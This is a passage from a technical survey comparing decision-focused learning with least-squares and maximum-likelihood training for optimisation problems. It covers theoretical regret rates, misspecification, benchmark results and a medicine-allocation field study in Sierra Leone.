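Stock ordering, which operations researchers call the newsvendor problem, is the standard exception. In the version used by Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, each unsold item costs 1 and each item that customers wanted but the shop lacked costs 5. If the shop orders $w$ and demand turns out to be $z$, the cost is

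$$(w - z)^+ + 5\,(z - w)^+,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. One more item costs 1 if demand is below $w$ and saves 5 if demand is above it. At the best order the two balance, so $P(z \le w) = 5\,P(z > w)$, and the shop should order the quantity that covers demand with probability $5/6$.

Suppose daily demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The $5/6$ quantile is 119.3, and ordering that much costs 30.0 a day on average, compared with 47.9 for ordering the mean. A shop that forecast average demand perfectly and ordered that amount would pay 60% more than necessary.

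Prediction-focused training can still work here, but the model has to predict more than the mean. If the shop fits a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the solver returns an order of $\theta + 0.967\sigma$.

Hu and colleagues point out another way to return to the linear case. If the shop has $K$ possible orders, it can treat the cost of each order as a separate unknown, and it then needs only the $K$ average costs to choose the best order. For orders between 0 and 200, the shop needs 201 forecasts instead of one.

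### Near-ties and the speed of learning

For linear problems, the bound above gives least squares a convergence rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Hu and colleagues prove that decision-focused training has the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the model class contains $\mu$ and is not too complex. But they show that both methods usually converge faster, and that the improvement is larger for least squares.

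Their simplest example has a single unknown cost $c$ and a decision $w$ between $-1$ and $1$. The feature $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the average cost at a given $x$ is $x$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The right decision is therefore $1$ when $x$ is negative and $-1$ when it is positive. The model class contains the functions $x - \theta$, so training only has to find the threshold $\theta$, whose true value is 0.

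A positive $\theta$ leads to the wrong decision whenever $x$ lies between 0 and $\theta$. Each mistake costs $2x$, and $x$ has density $1/2$, so the regret is

$$\int_0^\theta 2x \cdot \tfrac12\,dx = \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

Least squares estimates $\theta$ as the average of $x_i - c_i$, which is the average noise with its sign reversed. This estimate has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected regret is $\sigma^2/(2n)$.

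Decision-focused training picks the $\theta$ with the lowest average cost on the training set. Its regret is harder to calculate, so Hu and colleagues simulated it with $\sigma^2 = 1$, 500 repetitions and sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On logarithmic axes, regret fell with a slope of $-1.02$ for least squares and $-0.669$ for decision-focused training, which match rates of $1/n$ and $1/n^{2/3}$. At these rates, 64 times as much data would cut regret to about 1/64 of its original value for least squares and about 1/16 for decision-focused training.

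A rough calculation explains the exponent of 2/3. To distinguish a threshold of $\theta$ from the true threshold of 0, decision-focused training can only use cases with $x$ between 0 and $\theta$, because both thresholds give the same decision everywhere else. There are about $n\theta/2$ such cases. Up to constant factors, their noise changes the average training cost by about $\sqrt{\theta/n}$, while the true difference in cost is about $\theta^2$. Training can rule out a threshold of $\theta$ only if $\theta^2$ is larger than $\sqrt{\theta/n}$, so $\theta$ must exceed about $n^{-1/3}$. Squaring this gives a regret of about $n^{-2/3}$. Least squares uses all $n$ cases and gets within about $n^{-1/2}$ of the true threshold.

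Without noise, least squares would find $\theta$ exactly. Decision-focused training still could not distinguish between thresholds that lie between the same two neighbouring values of $x$, so its regret would be of order $1/n^2$.

The argument extends to problems with many decisions. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference in average cost between the best corner of $S$ and the cheapest corner that is not optimal. Hu and colleagues assume that small gaps are rare:

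$$P\big(0 < \Delta(x) \le \delta\big) \le (\gamma\delta/B)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0,$$

where $B$ is the greatest length of a permitted decision and $\gamma$ is a constant. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties. Every problem satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0$. The example with one threshold has $\alpha = 1$, and so do problems in which $\mu$ is linear and the features have a bounded density. If the gap never falls below some minimum, $\alpha$ can be as large as one likes.

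The proof for least squares then goes as follows:

1. If the forecast at $x$ is a distance $e$ from $\mu(x)$, the regret there is at most $2Be$.
2. A wrong decision has a regret of at least $\Delta(x)$. An error of size $e$ can therefore do harm only where $\Delta(x) \le 2Be$.
3. By the near-tie condition, such an $x$ occurs with probability at most $(2\gamma e)^\alpha$.
4. The average regret is at most the product of the two, which is proportional to $e^{1+\alpha}$. A typical error is about $n^{-1/2}$, so the regret is about $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$.
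5. Some errors are larger than typical. Sort them into bands, each twice as wide as the one before. The probability of an error falls so quickly with its size that all the bands together add only a constant factor.

The last step requires forecasts that are accurate at almost every $x$, and a low average error is not enough. Linear models meet this requirement if their features are bounded and none is redundant.

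For decision-focused training, Hu and colleagues obtain a regret of about $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ if we also assume that exact ties have probability zero. The same rough calculation as before gives this exponent, because only cases close to a tie help improve the decisions.

| Near-tie exponent $\alpha$ | Regret of least squares | Regret of decision-focused training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no restriction) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
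| 1 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| 2 | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ |
| very large | faster than any fixed power | close to $n^{-1}$ |

Hu and colleagues show that the slower rate is the best any method can guarantee when the only assumption is that the class contains the best decision rule. Least squares relies on the stronger assumption that the class contains the true average costs.

In the two-road example, the class of straight lines contains a perfect decision rule but not the true costs. With more data, the regret of decision-focused training therefore falls to zero, while the regret of least squares stays at 0.013. If the class contained neither the true costs nor a perfect rule, both methods would keep some regret, but decision-focused training would still converge to the best rule in the class.

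A more flexible regression method could avoid misspecification, but it learns more slowly when there are many features. For a function $\mu$ with roughly $\beta$ derivatives and $p$ features, Hu and colleagues construct a prediction-focused method whose regret is about $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+p)}$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, this is $n^{-2/3}$ for two features and $n^{-2/7}$ for ten.

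The rates for decision-focused training also assume that it finds the model with the lowest training regret, which is usually too hard to compute. These rates do not cover SPO+, which Hu and colleagues used as a substitute in a simulated routing problem. SPO+ had higher regret than least squares when the model was flexible or used the correct features, and lower regret when the model was linear and too simple.

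### When the decision changes smoothly

The shop has no near-ties of this kind, because a slightly different forecast leads to a slightly different order. In smooth problems the regret of both methods falls as $1/n$ when the model is well-specified, and they differ only by a constant factor. Elmachtoub and colleagues worked out this factor in 2023 for three ways of using data:

- Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter $\theta$ under which the observed outcomes are most probable, and the solver then finds the best decision $w_\theta$ for that distribution.
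- Decision-focused training chooses the $\theta$ whose decision $w_\theta$ would have had the lowest average cost on the past data.
- Sample average approximation does without a model and chooses the decision with the lowest average cost on the past data.

The third method does not carry over directly to problems with features, since it could simply memorise a different decision for each past case.

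If the model is well-specified, $n$ times the regret of each method converges to a limiting random variable, which we can write as $G_{\text{ML}}$, $G_{\text{DFL}}$ and $G_{\text{SAA}}$. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that

$$P(G_{\text{ML}} > t) \le P(G_{\text{DFL}} > t) \le P(G_{\text{SAA}} > t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, which is a stronger result than a lower average regret. With enough data, maximum likelihood exceeds any given level of regret no more often than the other two methods do.

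The comparison between the first two methods rests on the shape of the regret near the true parameter $\theta_0$. Since $\theta_0$ leads to the best decision, the expected cost is flat there, and a small error in the estimate $\hat\theta$ causes a regret of about

$$\tfrac12(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^\top H\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected cost with respect to $\theta$. Both methods have the same $H$, so only the spread of their estimates matters. Here the Cramér–Rao bound applies. It gives a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, determined by how sharply the probability of the data changes with $\theta$. Maximum likelihood reaches this limit in large samples. Decision-focused training estimates the same $\theta_0$ from the same data, so its estimates cannot have a smaller spread.

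Suppose the shop's planner knows that the standard deviation of demand is 20 and only has to estimate the mean. Maximum likelihood estimates it with the average of past demand, which gives an order with a standard error of $20/\sqrt n$. Decision-focused training can reach any order by adjusting $\theta$, so it picks the one with the lowest past cost, which is the $5/6$ quantile of the observed demands and has a standard error of $29.8/\sqrt n$. The expected regret is about $15/n$ for maximum likelihood and $33/n$ for decision-focused training. After 50 days of data, these would be 0.30 and 0.67 a day, compared with a best achievable cost of 30.0.

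Decision-focused training therefore needs about 2.2 times as many days of data to do as well as prediction-focused training. The quantile depends on how many demands fall on each side of the order, while the average also depends on how far away they fall. That extra information is useful if the normal model is correct.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose instead that the planner assumes a standard deviation of 10 when it is really 20. Maximum likelihood still finds the correct mean of 100, but the solver adds only 9.7 and orders 109.7. The shop then has a regret of about 4.0 a day, however much data it collects. Decision-focused training overestimates the mean as 109.7, so the solver orders the correct amount, 119.3. The line $10x - 9$ in the two-road example also led to a good decision despite forecasting poorly.

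Elmachtoub and colleagues prove this ordering in general. Let $v(\theta)$ be the true expected cost of the decision $w_\theta$, and let $v^*$ be the cost of the best decision. As $n$ grows, the two regrets converge to

$$\kappa_{\text{ML}} = v(\theta_{\text{ML}}) - v^* \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa_{\text{DFL}} = v(\theta_{\text{DFL}}) - v^*,$$

where $\theta_{\text{ML}}$ is the parameter whose distribution is closest to the truth in likelihood and $\theta_{\text{DFL}}$ is the parameter with the lowest expected cost. Since no parameter has a lower expected cost than $\theta_{\text{DFL}}$, it follows that $\kappa_{\text{DFL}} \le \kappa_{\text{ML}}$. The regret of sample average approximation goes to zero, because it has no model that could be wrong. The order of the three methods is therefore the reverse of the order under a correct model.

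However, the advantage of decision-focused training can be small. Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated a shop with five products whose average demands are $\theta, 2\theta, \dots, 5\theta$, with a true $\theta$ of 3. Each product's demand has a standard deviation of 1, but the model assumes 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and adjusting $\theta$ alone cannot correct all of these errors. The best achievable cost is 7.5. A direct calculation gives a limiting regret, which is the cost above that minimum, of about 7.6 for maximum likelihood and 6.8 for decision-focused training.

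### From a switch to a sliding scale

Together, the two results imply that the better method changes abruptly once the model is even slightly wrong. In the limit, maximum likelihood does better if the assumed standard deviation is exactly 20, but decision-focused training does better if it is 19.99, because any fixed error outweighs sampling noise as the data grow. In their 2025 paper on misspecification, Elmachtoub and colleagues call the earlier comparison "discontinuous" and replace it with one that depends on the size of the error and the amount of data.

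They expand each regret into terms of decreasing size:

$$R_{\text{ML}} \approx \kappa_{\text{ML}} + g^\top(\hat\theta_{\text{ML}} - \theta_{\text{ML}}) + \frac{G_{\text{ML}}}{n}, \qquad R_{\text{DFL}} \approx \kappa_{\text{DFL}} + \frac{G_{\text{DFL}}}{n}.$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the expected cost at $\theta_{\text{ML}}$, and $G_{\text{ML}}$ and $G_{\text{DFL}}$ now describe the remaining random part under the misspecified model. Decision-focused training is at least as good in the first term, for the reason already given. It is also at least as good in the second term, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$, because the cost curve is flat at $\theta_{\text{DFL}}$ but usually slopes at $\theta_{\text{ML}}$. Small estimation errors around $\theta_{\text{DFL}}$ therefore barely change the expected cost. Neither method is always better in the third term, but maximum likelihood can still be better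 there if the model is close enough to the truth.

The shop example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the planner assumes a standard deviation of 18 instead of 20. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood would order 117.4, about two items too few, for a regret of 0.14. Ordering one more item would then save about 0.15 a day, so random errors in the order change the cost in proportion to their size. These changes average to zero, but they make the regret less predictable. The third term averages about $16/n$ for maximum likelihood and $33/n$ for decision-focused training.

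The table gives the expected regret per day, calculated from these large-sample formulas. Decision-focused training has the same regret in every case, because its order quantity is the observed $5/6$ quantile whatever standard deviation the planner assumes.

| Days of data | Decision-focused | Maximum likelihood, assumed s.d. 20 (correct) | Assumed s.d. 18 | Assumed s.d. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
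| 50 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 4.5 |
| 120 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 4.1 |

With the slightly wrong model, maximum likelihood is better with less than about four months of data and worse with more. With the badly wrong model, maximum likelihood is worse in every row.

A planner may care about the chance of a large regret as well as the average. Elmachtoub and colleagues compare the two methods by the probability that regret exceeds a threshold $t$. For thresholds between $\kappa_{\text{DFL}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{ML}}$, decision-focused training is almost certain to do better once there is enough data. For much higher thresholds, maximum likelihood can be safer if the model is only slightly wrong. In the shop with an assumed standard deviation of 18 and 200 days of data, decision-focused training has the lower expected regret, 0.17 against 0.23. But under a normal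 approximation, it is more than twice as likely as maximum likelihood to order at least seven items too few. Both probabilities are below one in 2,000, so the difference would matter only to a shop for which a rare large shortage is very costly.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* puts misspecification and sampling noise on the same scale. Sampling noise is of the order of $1/\sqrt n$. The paper lets the distance between the model and the truth shrink as $n^{-s}$, so that it can compare the two in the limit. (The paper writes the exponent as $\alpha$, but it has nothing to do with the near-tie exponent.) There are three cases:

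- If $s > 1/2$, the misspecification is mild. It is negligible next to the noise, and maximum likelihood has the lowest regret.
- If $s < 1/2$, the misspecification is severe. The noise is now negligible, and sample average approximation has the lowest regret, followed by decision-focused training.
- If $s = 1/2$, the two are balanced. Maximum likelihood has the lowest variance and the highest bias, sample average approximation has the reverse, and the lowest regret depends on the problem.

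Decision-focused training comes between the other two in both bias and variance. In the shop, assuming a standard deviation of 18 makes the order 1.9 items too low, which is about the same as the standard error of the maximum likelihood order after 120 days, 1.8 items.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* derives a formula for the bias in the decision and identifies errors that have almost no effect on it. The model can absorb some of these errors by changing its parameters. If demand is slightly higher than expected every day, for example, the shop's estimate of the mean rises. Other errors do not affect the decision at all. The shop might be wrong about how demand varies on quiet days, but the order stays correct if the error changes neither the average nor the $5/6$ quantile. A statistical test that rejects the model therefore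 does not establish which training method will have lower regret.

These results also assume that a single parameter value is best. This limits their use for large models, because many settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same predictions. Elmachtoub and colleagues add that a correct model may need so many parameters that its estimates vary too much in a small sample. A simpler model that is slightly wrong can then lead to better decisions.

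### Maximum likelihood and squared error

The results for smooth problems compare decision-focused training with maximum likelihood, while most prediction-focused training minimises squared error. The two coincide if the noise is Gaussian with constant variance $\sigma^2$. The negative log-likelihood is then

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(z_i - h(x_i)\big)^2 + \text{constant},$$

and the $h$ that minimises it is the least-squares fit. When the model predicts several quantities at once, their noise also has to be independent and equally large. If the variance differs from case to case, maximum likelihood gives less weight to the noisier cases. If the noise follows a double-exponential distribution, it minimises absolute error instead.

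Even when the model is well specified, squared error can lose to decision-focused training in smooth problems. Suppose the shop knows the shape of its demand distribution and only has to estimate its location, but demand has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. The average of past demand then converges more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, because a few extreme days can dominate it, while the observed $5/6$ quantile still converges at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Decision-focused training would eventually have lower regret than squared error, although maximum likelihood with the right distribution would do at least as well as either.

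The results for linear problems do not have this gap. Hu and colleagues analyse least squares itself and assume bounded costs instead of Gaussian noise.

### Which assumptions does a shift break?

All these theorems assume independent training cases. Traffic and demand often depend on what happened the day before, so a thousand consecutive days may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. This dependence can occur without any shift, and it makes the sample sizes in the formulas overstate the information available to both methods.

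The theorems also assume that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. Under covariate shift, a model that contains the true relation for all inputs still contains it, but near-ties may become more common. Covariate shift also changes which parameters are best for a misspecified model, because $v(\theta)$ is an average over the inputs. Under conditional shift or support shift, even a perfect estimate of the average costs under the training distribution can be wrong at deployment.

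Under misspecification, decision-focused training has the lower limiting regret because $\theta_{\text{DFL}}$ minimises the expected cost of the training problem under the training distribution. If the problem or the distribution changes, $\theta_{\text{DFL}}$ may no longer minimise expected cost, and $\kappa_{\text{DFL}} \le \kappa_{\text{ML}}$ can fail.

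## What have experiments found when no shift is imposed?

Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Squared error does about as well as decision-focused training, or better, when the model can fit the true costs, and it falls behind as the fit gets worse. The size of the gap depends on the decision problem and the surrogate loss.

### A benchmark with adjustable misspecification

Many comparisons use an artificial test that Elmachtoub and Grigas devised. A driver crosses a grid of 25 junctions and 40 roads from one corner to the opposite one. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, the $p$ features are independent standard normal numbers, and the cost of road $j$ is

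$$c_j = \left[\frac{1}{3.5^{\deg}}\left(\frac{(Bx)_j}{\sqrt p} + 3\right)^{\deg} + 1\right]\epsilon_j.$$

Here $B$ is a random matrix of zeros and ones that determines which features affect which road, and $\epsilon_j$ is noise. The predictor is always linear, so it is well-specified at degree 1 and becomes more misspecified as the degree rises.

The table shows how wrong a straight line is for a road whose cost depends on half of the features. The columns give $(Bx)_j$ in standard deviations from its mean, and the costs exclude noise. The last row gives the predictions of the straight line with the lowest expected squared error.

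| | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at degree 2 | 1.21 | 1.43 | 1.73 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Cost at degree 8 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 2.58 | 7.40 |
| Best line at degree 8 | −0.80 | 0.58 | 1.95 | 3.33 | 4.71 |

A line accounts for about 97% of the variance in this cost at degree 2 and 43% at degree 8, by direct calculation. At degree 8 the road's cost is usually little more than 1 but occasionally very high. The best-fitting line overestimates the cost on ordinary days, underestimates it on the highest-cost days, and predicts a negative cost on the lowest-cost days.

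### Routes and knapsacks

Lee and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 noise-free cases, tested it on 500 others, and repeated this with five random seeds. They compared squared error with five decision-focused methods. Four of these, SPO+, the Fenchel–Young loss, PEAR and DBB (differentiation of black-box solvers), appear in the discussion of surrogates. The fifth, LAVA, avoids calling the solver during training by computing neighbouring corners of the permitted set in advance. The table gives normalised regret in percent on the route problem, with the range of average training times across the four degrees.

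| Training loss | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.135 | 1.97 | 6.56 | 15.4 | 6–9 |
| SPO+ | 0.120 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 4.4 | 42–49 |
| Fenchel–Young | 0.177 | 0.95 | 2.44 | 5.2 | 48–75 |
| DBB | 0.509 | 2.13 | 7.00 | 14.8 | 85–139 |
| LAVA | 0.104 | 0.85 | 2.48 | 6.2 | 38–45 |
| PEAR | 0.104 | 0.77 | 2.14 | 4.2 | 24–38 |

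At degree 2, squared error and SPO+ differ by 0.015 points, which is less than either method's standard deviation across seeds. At degree 8, they differ by 11 points, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 1.5, so SPO+ has a clear advantage.

The pattern was similar when the task was to pack the most valuable selection from 100 items, although regret rose much less steeply with the degree. From degree 2 to degree 8, regret rose from 0.35% to 2.3% for squared error, from 0.29% to 0.76% for SPO+, and from 0.29% to 0.44% for PEAR. But at degree 2, squared error had lower regret than the three remaining decision-focused methods.

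In these tests, Lee and colleagues stopped training each model when its regret on a validation set no longer improved, so the decision had some influence even on the models trained on squared error. Stopping those models based on prediction error instead might have produced a somewhat different baseline.

Lee and colleagues also added noise at degree 8 by multiplying each cost by a random factor. At the highest setting, the factor was drawn from between 0.5 and 1.5, which raised regret on the route problem to 20.7% for squared error and 10.5% for SPO+. Because the factor averages 1, the noise leaves the mean cost given the features unchanged and doesn't make the linear model more misspecified, although they present it as a test of misspecification. Instead, it adds variation that the features can't predict, which raises every method's regret. The results are consistent with this, since the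 gap between the two methods narrowed only from 11.0 to 10.2 points, while the ratio of their regrets fell from 3.5 to 2.0. PEAR, the Fenchel–Young loss and SPO+ also became indistinguishable, with regrets within about 0.1 points of each other.

### The choice of surrogate

DBB took the longest to train on the route problem, but it had higher regret than squared error at degrees 2, 4 and 6. At degree 8 its regret was 0.6 points lower, which is well within the variation across seeds. Decision-focused training can therefore produce a regret of 4% or 15% on the same data, depending on the surrogate.

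Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, offer a possible explanation. Let $V(\hat c)$ be the lowest predicted cost, $\min_{w \in S} \hat c^\top w$. If we add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the true costs to the forecast, the rate at which $V$ changes is exactly the true cost of the chosen decision:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda} V(\hat c + \lambda c)\Big|_{\lambda = 0} = c^\top w^*(\hat c).$$

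A training loss can approximate this derivative by comparing $V$ at two points a distance $h$ apart. DBB in effect uses a forward difference, from $\hat c$ to $\hat c + hc$. Since $V$ is concave, its slope falls over this step, so the forward difference can understate the true cost but not overstate it. The loss then makes bad decisions look better than they are, especially with the large steps that DBB's developers recommend.

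Gupta and Huang look backward instead:

$$\frac{V(\hat c) - V(\hat c - hc)}{h}.$$

The backward difference can only overstate the decision's cost. In the earlier one-dimensional problem, with a true value of 4 and $h = 1$, a forecast of −3 leads to a decision that costs 4. The forward difference is 3 and the backward difference is 4. With a forecast of 1, the decision costs nothing, but the forward difference is 0 and the backward difference is 3, so the backward loss still penalises a correct decision that is close to the boundary.

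As the data grow and $h$ shrinks, the backward loss approaches the true one. Gupta and Huang prove that, under some conditions on the data distribution, the model that minimises the backward loss reaches the lowest regret in its class, even if the class is misspecified. But the loss is not convex, so gradient descent may fail to find that minimum. In their experiments, they started from the SPO+ solution.

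They tested the losses on a problem similar to the two-road problem. The decision is whether to take an option whose average cost falls steeply from 2, crosses zero at $x = 0.5$, and bends at $x = 0.55$. In the version without the bend, a linear model was well-specified, and every method, including squared error, had a regret below 0.6% with only 20 training cases.

When the cost instead stayed flat at −0.2 up to $x = 2$, the best-fitting line crossed zero in the wrong place. By direct calculation, it crosses at about 1.14, and a planner who relied on it would forgo about 42% of the achievable gain. A falling line that crosses at 0.5 would lose nothing. Regret rose almost as fast with SPO+ as with squared error, and more slowly with the new losses. SPO+ should have done well here if misspecification were all that mattered. It also got worse as the noise became less symmetric, which agrees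 with the condition in its consistency proof, but it did poorly even with symmetric noise.

SPO+ may do well on the standard grid because it is a fairly easy test for a surrogate. Gupta and Huang point out that when road costs are random, many routes are probably close to the best one. On the standard grid at degree 6, their losses did about as well as SPO+ and the Fenchel–Young loss. They then built a harder grid with one safe route and one risky route, where a single feature determines which of the two is best and all the other roads are worse. On that grid, their losses had clearly lower regret than SPO+.

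### Where squared error matched or beat decision-focused methods

The broadest comparison is still in the survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, who tested eleven methods, one of them prediction-focused, on seven problems. They tuned each method for low regret on validation data and then ran it ten times.

On the route problem with ±50% noise, squared error had the lowest regret at degree 1, SPO+ was slightly worse, and the other methods were considerably worse. Hu and colleagues' theory predicts this order for a well-specified linear problem. At degree 2, squared error and SPO+ tied for the lowest regret. By degree 8, nine of the ten decision-focused methods beat squared error.

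On a synthetic portfolio problem with a limit on risk, squared error did well at every degree. SPO+ had slightly lower regret except at degree 1, but four methods, including DBB and the Fenchel–Young loss, did worse than squared error. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues suspect that these methods, designed for linear constraints, do not suit the quadratic risk limit.

The most one-sided result came from terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft. A neural network predicted the cost of crossing each square from an image of the terrain, and the solver found the lowest-cost path. Every decision-focused method that could be run beat training on squared error, which did worse as the maps grew from 12 to 30 squares a side. The survey's explanation is that a larger map gives the solver more decision variables, so prediction errors of the same size are more likely to change at least one of them. A flexible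 image model is much less obviously misspecified than a straight line fitted to degree-8 data, so misspecification in the usual sense may not fully explain the advantage of decision-focused training.

The remaining problems gave mixed results:

- For scheduling jobs around Irish electricity prices, six methods, including SPO+ and DBB, did well. Two losses that train the model to rank solutions had higher regret than squared error, because their training did not settle down.
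- For packing problems built from the same price data, DBB had the lowest regret at two of the three capacities. The Fenchel–Young loss did poorly, especially when the bag was large.
- For matching scientific articles that cite each other, all methods had regrets above 80%. In two of the three versions, most decision-focused methods did no better than a model trained to predict the citations.

DBB won on packing, lost on portfolios and roughly tied with squared error on Lee and colleagues' routes. SPO+ was seldom the best method in the survey, but its results were consistently good, so it is a reasonable first choice for linear problems, with the caveat from Gupta and Huang's example.

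The survey also cites a delivery-routing study in which decision-focused training had no advantage. The researchers attributed this to having fewer than 200 training cases. That is plausible, since decision-focused training learns slowly in theory, but a single study cannot rule out other causes.

### A stock portfolio

Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on share prices from 2010 to 2024 for companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. A model predicted each share's return over the next 21 trading days from the previous 63. The solver then chose a portfolio by weighing expected return against risk, without short-selling, and rebalanced it every 21 days at a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded. Besides PEAR, they trained models through two general-purpose differentiable solvers, QPTH and CvxpyLayers.

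| Training method | Normalised regret (%) | Cumulative return (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 90.8 ± 2.1 | 89 ± 22 | 33 |
| QPTH | 87.9 ± 7.3 | 140 ± 116 | 148 |
| CvxpyLayers | 87.4 ± 7.4 | 135 ± 79 | 322 |
| PEAR | 85.4 ± 6.9 | 184 ± 86 | 122 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five seeds. All the regrets are very high because the benchmark is an investor who knows the next month's returns, which nobody can predict well.

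PEAR's regret is 5.4 points lower than squared error's. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 3.2 points, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors. With five runs per method, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The gaps for the other two methods are one standard error or less. All three methods compute essentially the same gradient on this problem, so their results are not three separate confirmations.

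The difference in returns, 184% against 89%, is about 2.4 standard errors, which is still inconclusive with so few runs. Repeating the experiment with different seeds also doesn't show how the methods would do in another market. Every run used the same test period, which lasted about two years, or some 24 rebalancing dates, judging by the annualised return of 37.5% and cumulative return of 89% for squared error. A few shares that did exceptionally well in that time could account for much of the difference.

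The test is weak evidence in favour of decision-focused training. Such training did not appear to make decisions worse on average, but its results varied more from seed to seed, which is a risk for an investor who trains a model once and has to use the result.

Gupta and Huang's own portfolio test used monthly returns of 12 American industry indices. They drew months at random from a single decade, so that training and test data had the same distribution, and added noise to the features to make prediction harder. Again every method had high regret, but their backward loss and a related loss did notably better than SPO+ and squared error. Their test averaged over 100 trials, so its ranking of the methods is better supported than the one from five seeds, at least for that decade.

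### The cost of training

Prediction-focused training is faster because it does not solve the decision problem. In Lee and colleagues' route experiments, it took 6 to 9 seconds, compared with 24 to 139 seconds for the decision-focused methods. On their packing problem, SPO+ reached the 600-second limit at every degree without meeting the stopping rule, but it still had lower regret than squared error.

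The difference in training time grows with the difficulty of the decision problem. In the survey, one packing problem took about 0.001 seconds to solve and the hardest scheduling problem about 0.1 seconds. On scheduling, SPO+, DBB and two other methods took almost 100 times as long as squared error to go through the training data once. Methods that stored earlier solutions and called the solver for only 5% of cases were much faster, and one of them, a contrastive loss, usually had about as little regret as SPO+.

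The extra computation is needed only during training. After that, both kinds of model make a forecast and call the solver once per decision, so a planner who trains a model once and uses it for years may hardly notice the difference. But on a large enough problem, training may not finish at all, as happened with a medical supply problem in Sierra Leone.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Every three months, Sierra Leone's government divides a limited stock of free medicines among more than a thousand health facilities. In *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022) tried two existing decision-focused methods on the country's records. One had not finished after two days, and the other had completed only three passes through the data after several hours.

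They developed a cheaper method based on the observation that a facility with full shelves does not need an accurate forecast. It works in three steps:

1. Train a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, on squared error.
2. Solve the allocation problem once, and calculate how strongly a small error in each demand forecast would affect the amount of unmet demand.
3. Retrain the forest with these sensitivities as weights, so that it concentrates on the forecasts that matter.

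Chung and colleagues used the same kind of forest and the same allocation procedure with both losses, and tested them on the most recent month of records. The decision-aware version left less demand unmet for all eight medicines they considered. At ten facilities that received large allocations, unmet demand was 13% with the decision-aware version and 18% with squared error. At ten that received small allocations, it was 11% and 17%.

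This test nearly isolates the effect of the training loss, but it covers only one month. The formula for the new loss also applies its weights to absolute errors, while the baseline minimises squared errors, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

Chung and colleagues (2026) later published the field study in *Nature* as *Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning*. They introduced a tool based on this method to the country's districts in stages and estimated its effect by synthetic difference-in-differences. This technique weights the untreated districts so that their earlier trend matches that of the treated ones, then compares how much the two groups changed after the tool arrived. A shock that affects the whole country equally, such as a power cut, therefore cancels out.

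Consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19% in the treated districts. Penn Today's *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low-Cost AI* reports that there were five such districts and describes consumption as a proxy for access to medicine. Sierra Leone's government has since extended the AI tool nationwide, and it now covers an estimated two million women and young children. Officials can override its recommendations. Under the old system, 42% of facilities' requests went unfulfilled, according to *AI tool helps get needed medicine throughout Sierra Leone*, a case study from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

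The 19% is the effect of replacing the existing Excel-based allocation process with an entirely new system, not of the training loss alone. In Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper*, the research team describes two other new components. Multi-task learning trains a single model on all facilities and products together, so that clinics with poor records benefit from patterns found elsewhere. "Catalytic priors" pull the forecasts for such clinics towards an estimate based on the local population. The team also built a web application and trained the staff who used it. Isolating the effect of the loss would have required giving some districts allocations from the same system trained on squared error.

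Consumption rose by 32% at facilities that the old system had served poorly, which suggests that the tool's other components mattered. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the tool corrected for uneven data quality, which is the purpose of the shared model and the population estimates. A version trained on squared error could have included both components.

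## What happens when the data change after training?

Once training is over, a predictor and its solver form a fixed rule that turns each input $x$ into a decision, provided the decision problem stays the same. Write $w_{\text{DFL}}(x)$ and $w_{\text{MSE}}(x)$ for the decisions of the two predictors. If we subtract one regret from the other, the cost of the best decision in hindsight cancels. The gap under a deployment distribution $Q$ is therefore

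$$R_Q(h_{\text{DFL}}) - R_Q(h_{\text{MSE}}) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\mu_Q(x)^\top\big(w_{\text{DFL}}(x) - w_{\text{MSE}}(x)\big)\right],$$

where $\mu_Q(x)$ is the average cost vector at $x$ during deployment. Only inputs on which the two predictors lead to different decisions contribute. In the two-road example, the least-squares line $2x - 2/3$ and the zero-regret line $2x - 1$ disagree only when $x$ is between 5/6 and 1. Covariate shift changes how often such inputs occur, and conditional shift changes what the decisions cost when they do.

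### Covariate shift when the model is right

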